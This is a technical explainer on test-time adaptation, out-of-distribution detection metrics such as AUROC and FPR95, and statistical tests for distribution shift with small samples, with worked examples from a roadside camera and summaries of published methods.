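# Adapting a model with few unlabelled test inputs, and judging detectors on small test sets

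## Test-time adaptation, detectors and sampling error

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. Suppose one sorts the traffic passing a roadside camera into cars, vans, lorries and buses, and was trained on pictures from clear days. One foggy morning, the camera stores 30 pictures, which nobody has labelled. What can the operator do with them?

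In principle, an operator with 30 unlabelled pictures taken in fog can compare them with the training pictures to find out whether the input has changed, or use them to adjust the classifier. A second program, a detector, can pick out the pictures on which the classifier's answer is likely to be worthless. If someone then labels the pictures, the operator can also estimate how often the classifier is right in fog. Each of these uses relies on a quantity calculated from only 30 pictures, so each is subject to chance error. Much of the practical trouble comes from that error and from losing track of which sample produced it.

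### Distribution shift and test-time adaptation

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For a model that classifies vehicles in pictures of a road, fog causes covariate shift because it changes how the pictures look but not what the labels mean. In label shift, also called prior shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. This happens if a motorway closes and its lorries are diverted onto the road, so that lorries make up more of the traffic.

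Test-time adaptation (TTA) means changing a trained model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. The source model is the model before any change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) distinguishes TTA from domain generalization, which happens entirely during training, and from domain adaptation, which normally needs the labelled training data as well as the new data. TTA needs the trained model but not its training data, which is useful when those data are private, as hospital images are, or too large to ship with a device.

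An adaptation procedure is a map that takes the source model f₀ and n unlabelled inputs x₁, …, xₙ and returns a new model. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) uses this form and lists "keep the source model" among the available actions. That option belongs there because nothing guarantees that the new model is better than the old one. The aim is higher accuracy on the new data, but computing accuracy requires labels, so the procedure has to improve a substitute measure. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), a benchmark of test-time adaptation on small devices, gives the entropy of the model's predictions as the typical example. Entropy is low whenever the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, even if that class is wrong.

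### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind the model's makers built it for, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a classifier, an input usually counts as OOD when none of the classifier's labels is right for it, as with a horse on the road. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) formally define a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution when practically all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has practically none. They add that a blurred picture of a dog is still ID for a classifier that knows dogs. By the same rule, a lorry in fog is ID, so the 30 pictures can show a marked distribution shift without containing any OOD inputs.

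Not every paper follows this rule, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the disagreement. The 2020 paper on the Generalized ODIN detector counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. Later researchers counted such images as ID, arguing that a model should cope with them. In failure detection, where the detector must catch the classifier's wrong answers, only images the classifier gets right count as ID.

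The sensible choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A traffic counter that discarded every foggy picture would be useless in winter. A driving system that hands control back to a person when its cameras are blinded has to detect the fog itself. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes a US investigation into nine incidents in which Tesla's check for poor visibility did not work in time. When a paper doesn't state which rule it uses, the label-based rule is the one to assume.

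### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a number, the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. Here a high score means a familiar input, so the detector accepts an input as ID if its score is at or above the threshold and flags it otherwise. (In some papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, a high score means an unfamiliar input; changing the sign converts one kind of score to the other.) Here are ten pictures from the roadside camera, with invented scores.

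| Picture | Score | True kind |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.97 | ID |
| Van | 0.94 | ID |
| Car in fog | 0.90 | ID |
| Bus | 0.83 | ID |
| Horse-drawn cart | 0.78 | OOD |
| Lorry in fog | 0.71 | ID |
| Tractor | 0.60 | OOD |
| Van in thick fog | 0.52 | ID |
| Deer | 0.41 | OOD |
| Plastic bag on the lens | 0.30 | OOD |

With a threshold of 0.70 and the ID pictures as positives, the detector accepts five of the six ID pictures, so its true positive rate, the share of positives it accepts, is 5/6, or 83%. It also accepts the cart, one of the four OOD pictures, so its false positive rate, the share of negatives it accepts, is 25%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds.

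The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Six ID and four OOD pictures make 24 pairs. Four ID pictures score above the cart, five above the tractor, and all six above the deer and above the bag. That puts 21 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that scores at random averages 0.5.

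A working detector needs a threshold, and FPR95 describes its performance at one. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Exactly 95% is impossible with six ID pictures. Accepting five gives only 83%, so the threshold has to fall to 0.52 to accept all six. At 0.52 the detector also accepts the cart and the tractor, which makes FPR95 50%. That result depends on a single picture, the van in thick fog. If the van had scored 0.65, FPR95 would have been 25%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 0.875 to 0.917.

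FPR95 in this sense treats ID inputs as the positives, as in the 2017 paper on the ODIN detector, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. For detectors that work like alarms, the anomalies are the positives instead, as in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026). FPR95 is then the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In the table, catching all four OOD pictures means flagging every picture that scores up to 0.78, including two of the six ID pictures, the lorry in fog and the van in thick fog. The same ten scores therefore give 33% instead of 50%. The AUROC is the same either way, provided the direction of the score is also reversed.

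Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) observed in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that researchers cite one another's papers while switching between the two versions without saying so. They proposed the names FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD, after the positive class. The original *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treated ID inputs as positives, and version 1.5 treated OOD inputs as positives. Below, FPR95 without a subscript means the ID-positive version, but the definition is worth looking up in an unfamiliar paper before comparing its numbers.

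### Four sample sizes

A statement that an experiment "used 30 images" can refer to any of four counts:

- the batch size, which is how many inputs the model processes in one step;
- the adaptation sample size, which is how many unlabelled inputs the adaptation procedure uses in all (together they form the adaptation set);
- the size of the calibration set, the samples from which the operator chooses a detector's threshold;
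- the size of the evaluation set, the labelled samples on which the operator judges the result.

Papers most often confuse batch size with adaptation sample size. Suppose the operator feeds the 30 foggy pictures through in batches of ten. Liang and colleagues distinguish three ways to proceed. The procedure can adapt to each batch separately, restarting from the source model each time, so each adaptation uses ten pictures. It can go through the batches once, in order, and carry over what it has learned, so the model has drawn on ten pictures, then 20, then 30. Or it can use all 30, several times if necessary, before it makes any prediction. The batch size is ten in all three cases. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a benchmark for models that link images with text, uses "episodic" for adaptation to one input at a time and "online" for adaptation along a stream of batches.

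These counts differ widely in real experiments. In one set of tests, Jhawar and Wang ran every adaptation method in batches of 32 on 2,000 images, about 60 times the batch size. Danilowski and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64 and used adaptation sets of up to 8,192 images. They measured accuracy both on the adaptation set itself and on 10,000 images with the same corruption, so an adaptation set of 128 images had an evaluation set of either 128 or 10,000.

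Operators use the calibration set to choose the threshold, usually so that the detector accepts a fixed share, often 95%, of samples known to be ID. If they choose it on the same labelled pictures that they later use to judge the detector, the detector will tend to look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues guard against the same problem when they tune a detector's settings by using 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for testing.

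Evaluating an OOD detector requires a set of ID images and a set of OOD images, and the smaller set can limit how reliable the result is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 48,365 ID images and 655 OOD images. The ID images determine the FPR95 threshold very precisely, but the rate itself is a proportion of only 655 images.

### Standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate made from a sample. For the average of n independent values, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single value. Chance deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, and dividing by n to get the average leaves 1/√n. For a proportion p, such as accuracy, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024)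 recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of foggy pictures in the long run. On 30 labelled pictures the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 62% or 78% would be nothing out of the ordinary. With 120 pictures it is 4.2 points, and with 3,000 it is 0.84. Halving the error takes four times as many pictures, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many. Since p(1−p) is never more than a quarter, the standard error of a share cannot exceed 1/(2√n). That comes to 9.1 points for 30 pictures and just under 2 for the 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues. (Turning a standard error into a trustworthy interval takes more care when samples are small.)

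The same arithmetic applies to unlabelled data. If a procedure adapts by estimating the average of some internal feature from the 30 foggy pictures, its estimate will be off by about s/√30, where s is the feature's standard deviation. A small sample can therefore spoil both the adaptation and, separately, the test of whether it worked. The standard error also covers only chance variation. If all 30 pictures come from one thin morning fog and the next fog is thick, the standard error doesn't include the error caused by that difference.

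The ordinary standard error formula also assumes independent inputs, but camera frames are rarely independent. Thirty frames from one second of video may all show the same lorry. Their effective sample size, which is the number of independent inputs that would carry as much information, is then close to one. Miller groups related questions into clusters and adds a term to the squared standard error for how much scores in the same cluster vary together. Each cluster counts as a single observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one if they are uncorrelated.

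Correcting the standard error for questions that share a passage matters more on some tests than on others. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and Miller's corrected standard error was three times the naive one, the error expected from about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by a tenth.

### Detectors that use the other test inputs

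Most OOD detectors score each input alone. The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. If a picture gets 0.80 for lorry, 0.12 for bus, 0.05 for van and 0.03 for car, its score is 0.80. The energy score uses the classifier's raw outputs f₁, …, f_C, one per class, before they are converted to probabilities. It equals T·log Σ exp(fᵢ/T), where T is a constant. Adding the same positive amount to every raw output raises the energy score but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the two scores can rank the same pictures differently. If the classifier stays fixed, a foggy picture gets the same score under either method whether the camera has stored 30 pictures or 30,000. A larger evaluation set therefore makes the measured AUROC more precise without improving the detector.

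Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that scoring each input separately ignores information in the other test inputs. Their method first scores every test input separately, then fits a linear regression that predicts those scores from the network's internal features. The prediction becomes the new score, so each input's score depends on the others. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, keep two running averages of features, one for inputs that look in-distribution and one for inputs that look out-of-distribution, and score each new input by its relative distance to the two.

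The number of test inputs affects how well a detector of this second kind scores them, as well as how precisely its performance can be measured. An AUROC measured on 10,000 images is a fair estimate of how well a per-input detector will do on 30 similar images, though an AUROC measured on those 30 would be noisy. For a detector that learns from its test inputs, the estimate holds only if 30 inputs are enough to learn from, and the order and mix of the inputs can matter too.

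Adaptation can turn a detector that scores each picture separately into one whose scores depend on the batch. The maximum softmax probability, for example, is computed from one picture at a time, but if the classifier recomputes its feature averages from every batch, each picture's score also depends on the other pictures in its batch.

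## Testing from a few inputs whether the data have shifted

The operator of the roadside camera can see fog but could miss a slow change in the camera's colour balance for weeks. A two-sample test can reveal such a change by comparing the new inputs with reference data, usually inputs held out from training. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The test computes a statistic, such as the difference in average brightness, and a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.

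A permutation test calculates the p-value by shuffling. Suppose the 30 new pictures are on average 12 units darker than 300 reference pictures. A program pools all 330, picks 30 at random to stand in for the new ones, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times. If the 30 picked are on average at least 12 units darker than the other 300 in 1% of the repeats, the p-value is 0.01.

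The test rejects the null hypothesis, and so raises an alarm, when the p-value is at most the significance level α, often 5%. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, call a test valid at level α if it raises a false alarm with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. It depends on α, which the operator chooses, and on the size of the shift, the number of inputs and the statistic.

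Testing a batch is a different task from flagging a single input. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that with only one new example, the problem becomes anomaly detection. If every picture is slightly darker than usual, each may still fall well within the normal range, while the average brightness of 30 pictures lies far outside the range expected by chance. One deer among 30 vehicles barely moves the average, but an OOD detector may flag it.

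### How many inputs a shift in an average takes

Suppose the test uses one number per picture, with standard deviation σ, and the reference set is so large that its own chance error is negligible. The average of n new pictures has a standard error of σ/√n. A one-sided test rejects when this average exceeds the reference average by more than z_α standard errors, where z_α is the distance that chance alone exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). To reject with probability 1−β, the true shift δ has to lie another z_β standard errors beyond that line (0.842 for 80% power). So δ = (z_α + z_β)σ/√n, which gives

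n ≈ (z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ².

At a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, (z_α + z_β)² is 6.18. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation therefore takes about 25 inputs, and detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 620. With 30 pictures, the smallest shift that the test detects with 80% power is 0.45 standard deviations.

These figures are optimistic. If the reference set is only as large as the new batch, its average is just as noisy, and the required n doubles. Each extra feature tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of features, which reduces power. With ten features, z_α rises to 2.576, and detecting a half-σ shift in one of them takes 47 inputs instead of 25. If the inputs are correlated, n has to be the effective sample size.

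With 20 inputs, a single feature and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test has 72% power against a shift of half a standard deviation (σ/2) but only 12% against a shift of σ/10. If the operator initially thinks a shift of σ/10 is as likely as no shift, a non-significant result lowers the probability of that shift from 50% to 48%. For a shift of σ/2, the same result would lower it to 23%. A non-significant result is therefore some evidence against a large shift but almost none against a small one. A confidence interval shows this more clearly, since a 95% interval from 20 inputs extends 0.44σ either side of the estimated shift.

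The formula also assumes that the operator fixes n in advance. Tenzer and colleagues note that this can waste inputs on an obvious shift and supply too few for a subtle one. But repeating an ordinary 5% test after each new input pushes the overall false-alarm rate above 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. In the betting version, an imaginary gambler bets against the null hypothesis, under rules that keep the gambler's expected wealth from growing if the hypothesis is true. In that case, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can check after every batch and raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

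### Detection rates on images and text

A test on thousands of raw pixel values tends to have little power, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. They simulated shifts in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), then tested 10 to 10,000 new images at the 5% level. The classifier's output, a list of one probability for each of the ten classes, worked best overall.

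They applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each class's probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. The KS statistic compares two cumulative curves, which give the share of each sample at or below every value, and equals the largest vertical gap between them. They also tried the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which handles all the numbers at once. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples, so it is near zero if the distributions match. Despite the heavy correction, the separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Their detection rates on the classifier's outputs were:

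| Size of shift | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 21% | 39% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 54% | 78% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The zeros are below the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows, so the procedure is very conservative with so few images. With 20 new images and a large reference set, the gap between the curves has to exceed about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and nearly 0.4 once the correction divides that level by ten.

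Shifts that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. With 20 images, the detection rate was 41% when the shift affected all of them and 15% when it affected a tenth. If a tenth of the inputs move by σ, the average moves by only σ/10, so the n in the formula grows a hundredfold. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better for shifts that affect only a few inputs.

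They also trained a second classifier on half of the data to tell new images from reference images, and checked on the other half whether it did better than guessing. With 20 new images, the classifier had only ten of them to learn from and ten to be tested on, and this method detected 3% of the shifts, compared with 28% for the KS tests. With 10,000 new images, it detected 67% and the KS tests detected 79%.

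Samples are much larger when the unit is a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, whose entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight question sets, generating 500 answers for each of the 80 pairs. Another model labelled each answer as faithful or hallucinated (factually wrong). A KS test comparing the two groups' pooled token entropies was significant at the 5% level in 72 of the 80 pairs, although the median KS distance was only 0.100.

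Villani and colleagues then drew subsamples of 50 to 10,000 tokens from each group, five times at each of eight sizes. Of the 3,200 tests, 2,090 (65%) rejected the null hypothesis. That rate averages over all eight sizes, so it isn't the power at any one of them. For two samples of n tokens each, a KS test at the 5% level rejects when the gap exceeds about 1.36√(2/n), which is 0.27 for 50 tokens, 0.10 for 370 and 0.02 for 10,000. A true distance of 0.1 is therefore hard to detect with 50 tokens but easy to detect with several thousand. Rejection rates rose with sample size in most pairs, though some pairs had not reached full power even at 10,000 tokens.

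Results from the largest subsamples call for some caution when hallucinations are rare. If 4% of tokens are hallucinated, 500 answers of up to 256 tokens contain at most about 5,100 hallucinated tokens. A sample of 10,000 such tokens has to repeat some of them, which makes the p-value too small.

The KS test also treats tokens as independent. Villani and colleagues checked this on 18,705 answers by correlating each token's entropy with the next one's. The median correlation ρ was 0.061, which gives an effective sample size of n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ), or about 0.89n, for n tokens. In 16% of the answers, ρ was above 0.3 or below −0.3; at ρ = 0.3 the effective size is only 0.54n. They argue that the false-alarm rate stays correct anyway because the KS test is "distribution-free", but this seems wrong. The term means that the test works for a continuous distribution of any shape. The test still requires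 independent observations, and positive correlation produces extra false alarms.

Correlation between neighbouring tokens also doesn't capture differences between whole answers, since a hard question can raise the entropy of every token in its answer. Miller's remedy works here if each answer is treated as a cluster. Suppose each answer has 50 tokens, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average is then 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times what it would be if the tokens were independent, so 10,000 tokens carry as much information as about 2,900 independent ones.

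Even when the pools clearly differ, a single answer can be hard to classify. When Villani and colleagues used the KS test to score one answer at a time, the median AUROC was 0.555, barely better than guessing.

### Shifts that do no harm

Given enough data, a two-sample test also detects differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, so that the reference images covered one half of the rotation and the new images the other half. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The researchers also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but no apparent effect on accuracy.

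To judge whether a shift was harmful, they took the images that the second classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained their true labels, and measured the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. This needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were images. It still needs some labels, though, and an operator may have none. (Even a harmful shift doesn't guarantee that adaptation will help.)

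### Tests based on disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed a test that aims to ignore harmless shifts without using new labels. Their method, Detectron, rests on the idea that if the training data settle how to label an input, a model can't label it differently without also getting training examples wrong. If the training data leave the label open, it can. The test works as follows:

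1. Take the deployed model, its labelled training data and n new inputs.
2. Train another model of the same type to label the training data correctly and, as far as that allows, to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs. Each new input has a weight of 1/(n+1), so disagreeing on all n of them counts for less than getting one more training example right.
3. Train further models on the new inputs where none has yet managed to disagree, and record the share of the n inputs on which at least one model disagrees.
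4. Do the same with reference inputs that played no part in training.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs is significantly higher.

An unbiased disagreement rate would require inputs that the disagreeing models had not trained on. Splitting 20 new inputs this way might leave ten for training and ten for measurement. Detectron uses all 20 for both. This makes the rate too high, but the reference rate in step 4 is too high for the same reason, so comparing them is still informative. Ginsberg and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods with as few as ten test inputs.

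Detectron has to keep the training data and train new models for every test. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids both. In training, the last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single value for each, so a program can sample many alternative sets of predictions with little computation. In calibration, the program draws m held-out reference inputs, samples the alternatives, and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's ordinary predictions. It repeats this many times to find how high the maximum goes by chance. After deployment, it does the same with m new inputs and raises an alarm if their maximum is above the 1−α quantile of the maxima from calibration. Both stages have to use the same m, because a rate from 20 inputs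 varies more than one from 200.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron and with a test on the classifier's outputs, on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart-disease data come from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. These are the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs, at a 10% significance level:

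| Data | Test on outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13%, 22%, 46% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 38%, 25%, 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 7%, 5%, 12% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 16%, 38%, 87% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

Ten inputs are enough for Camelyon17 but too few for the other two datasets, where both disagreement tests miss the shift more than half the time. On the heart data, D3M's detection rate falls from 38% to 25% when the sample doubles. This drop is probably chance, because the standard deviations over ten runs were 19 and 28 points, which makes the difference only about 1.2 standard errors. Nguyen and colleagues describe this noise as a weakness of D3M and leave the user to choose a batch size that gives a meaningful signal.

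They also derive a sample size for an idealised D3M with two classes. Let ε_f be the deployed model's error on the reference distribution, and let H be the set of models whose error there is no higher. For each model in H, take the rate at which it disagrees with the deployed model on the new distribution and subtract the rate on the reference distribution. The largest such difference is ξ, and the theory calls a shift deteriorating if ξ is above zero. Given plenty of labelled training data, detecting it with probability close to 1−β takes a number of inputs m of the order of

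((1 + √r)/(ξ − 2ε_f))² × (d + ln(1/β)).

Here d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its models are, and r is (d + ln(1/α))/(d + ln(1/β)). Halving ξ − 2ε_f quadruples the sample needed, as halving a shift in an average does. The result leaves out a constant factor, so an operator can't use it to work out whether 20 inputs are enough. It is informative only if ξ exceeds 2ε_f. For example, if the deployed model is wrong 10% of the time, some model in H must disagree with it over 20 percentage points more often on the new data.

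More inputs don't help D3M detect one kind of deteriorating shift. Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 5% and H contains two other models, A and B. Model A disagrees with the deployed model on 2% of reference inputs and 8% of new ones, while model B disagrees with it on 10% of reference inputs and 1% of new ones. Model A makes the shift deteriorating, with a ξ of 6 percentage points. But D3M compares only the highest disagreement rates, 10% on the reference data and 8% on the new data, so it finds no increase. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the power is at most a constant multiple of α, whatever the sample size. A more accurate deployed model makes the problem less likely, because H then excludes models such as B.

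Disagreement can also occur without a loss of accuracy, since the deployed model may be the one that is right. The D3M paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would imply lower accuracy, but no shift can satisfy it. The rate of disagreement would have to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error and κ is at least as large as the total variation distance between the distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the distributions give to any event, and disagreement is an event, so its rate can't rise by more than κ.

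CALD, a more recent test, applies the same idea to tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, briefly retrain only the model's decoder, its last part, to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a fixed set of labelled reference rows. These two aims conflict less when the batch has shifted, so the loss on the labelled rows tends to end up lower than it would for a familiar batch. CALD first runs this procedure on K reference batches, then raises an alarm when the loss for a new batch falls below the α quantile of those K losses.

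If nothing has changed, the new batch's loss is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 losses, which limits the false-alarm rate to α + 1/(K + 1). With α at 5% and the experiments' 50 calibration batches, the limit is about 7%. This guarantee holds for any finite K, but only if the settings are fixed in advance. It doesn't cover the main experiments, which used data known to have shifted to help choose the learning rate. A fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average, with false-alarm rates close to the limit.

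There is no comparable guarantee of power. Under the main theorem, the expected loss is lower after a shift, but only for shifts far from the reference data, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it. With batches of 128 rows, the better of two versions of CALD detected at least 99% of the shifts on six of seven harmful datasets and 71% on the heart data. Detection also depended heavily on the choice of foundation model. On Camelyon17, CALD detected every shift with one model and 19% with the other.

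CALD also raised an alarm in at least 98% of runs on a bank-marketing dataset that counted as benign. Accuracy there had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the 4.8-point threshold for harm, which comes from a bound on the chance error in 1,280 inputs. The loss may therefore be real even though it counts as benign. The shift in the Adult Income data was more clearly benign, since it raised accuracy by 9.4 points. CALD raised no alarm there, but 12 of the 15 rival methods did in practically every run. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such false alarms are hard to avoid because accuracy changes only when the shift moves inputs into or out of the region where the model is wrong, while a test on unlabelled inputs also detects movement elsewhere.

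## Deciding whether there are enough inputs to adapt

Even if a test shows that the 30 foggy pictures differ from the training pictures, changing the classifier can make it worse, because the chance error in estimates from 30 pictures can do more harm than the fog. Keeping the source model avoids this error, so the operator's decision depends on how large the shift is compared with the error in estimating it.

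### Keeping or moving a threshold

Jhawar and Wang work out this comparison exactly for a classifier with two classes and one number per input. For example, the classifier might tell lorries from cars by the logarithm of their length in the picture, on a scale with zero midway between the classes. The values are normally distributed around −μ for cars and μ for lorries, both with standard deviation σ, and the two classes are equally common. The source model classifies everything above zero as a lorry. A change in the camera's zoom multiplies every length by the same factor, which shifts every logarithm by the same amount, δ, and moves the best threshold from zero to δ.

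The operator can keep the threshold at zero or recentre, which means moving it to the average of n unlabelled inputs. In the long run that average equals δ, but in a sample it misses by a chance error E. A threshold at a distance t from the best place has an error rate of

g(t) = ½[Φ((t − μ)/σ) + Φ(−(t + μ)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This rate is lowest at t = 0 and rises towards one half as the threshold moves away in either direction.

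Keeping the threshold leaves it a distance δ from the best place, so its error rate is g(δ). Recentring leaves it a distance E away, so its error rate is the average of g(E), which is the same for every δ. With no shift, keeping is as good as possible and recentring is slightly worse, since E is almost never zero. As the shift grows, the error rate of keeping rises towards one half, while the error rate of recentring stays at the same lower value. The two are therefore equal at a single critical shift, and recentring is better only when the shift is larger than that.

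For small distances, g(t) is close to g(0) + ct², where c is a constant, so the crossing comes where δ² equals the average of E². The variance of a single input is μ² + σ². The μ² comes from the difference between the classes and the σ² from the spread within each. The average of n inputs therefore has a variance of (μ² + σ²)/n, which puts the critical shift at about

√(μ² + σ²)/√n.

For μ = 2 and σ = 1, this gives:

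| Inputs | Critical shift | Error rate after recentring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| 64 | 0.28 | 2.7% |
| 256 | 0.14 | 2.4% |

A threshold in exactly the right place has an error rate of 2.3%. The approximation is already good at 16 inputs, where the exact critical shift is 0.565. With a single input, recentring puts the threshold on that input, and the error rate is 25%.

In this example, four fifths of the variance comes from chance variation in the mix of cars and lorries. If 16 inputs happen to include ten lorries and six cars, that imbalance alone moves the average by 0.5.

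### Whether to wait for a significant test

An operator who waits for a statistically significant shift before adapting can miss out on useful adaptation. The critical shift is one standard error of the average, and a one-sided 5% test detects a shift of that size only 26% of the time, because it rejects only beyond 1.645 standard errors. If the shift is twice as large (1.12 with 16 inputs), recentring gives an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 9.5% for keeping the threshold, yet the test still misses the shift 36% of the time. For a shift of 0.5, recentring is worthwhile from about 20 inputs, but the test needs 124 to detect the shift with 80% power.

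Testing first offers some protection when nothing has changed. The next table gives the average squared distance between the chosen threshold and the best one, in squared standard errors. The extra error rate is roughly proportional to this squared distance. The figures come from a calculation in the toy model, for small shifts and a normally distributed average.

| Rule | No shift | Shift of 1 standard error | 2 | 3 | 4 |
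|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Recentre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recentre if the 5% test rejects | 0.22 | 1.21 | 1.95 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| Move partway | 0.42 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Statisticians call the third rule a pre-test estimator. *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter* (2020) analyses a family of these estimators and finds the same trade-off. A stricter test helps when there is no bias to correct, but it has higher worst-case regret, the largest shortfall against the best choice. The fourth rule is soft thresholding, which *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) compares with pre-testing. Here, the rule leaves the threshold alone if the average is within half a standard error of zero, and otherwise moves it by half a standard error less than full recentring would. At a shift of one standard error, soft thresholding beats both keeping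 the threshold and recentring it.

The best rule depends on how likely a large shift is. If the operator can see fog in the pictures, "no shift" is very unlikely, so a test that guards against adapting when nothing has shifted is of little use. Such a test is more useful for a routine nightly check on a camera that rarely changes.

### Break-even points in real models

Adaptation can also hurt real networks when the shift is mild. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested three methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The simplest method re-estimates feature averages and variances from each batch of 200 images. It raised mean accuracy over the 75 conditions by 12.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy in seven of them. All seven were milder cases of brightness,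 fog, contrast or defocus blur, on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate.

The method lost only 0.8 points on the mildest brightness change but gained 36.7 on the most severe impulse noise. Chance error in the batch estimates may explain only part of the losses on mild shifts. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size only at severities 3 and 5, so their results don't show whether larger batches would have removed those losses.

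A break-even number of inputs shows up more directly in work on language models. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, trained a program to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right. They then applied it to a version of the model that reinforcement learning had taught to search for information, and adapted it without labels. Their method samples five short answers to each question and learns a small correction that gives higher confidence where the answers agree more. In the AUROCs below, right answers are the positives:

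| Questions used to adapt | None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four datasets | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
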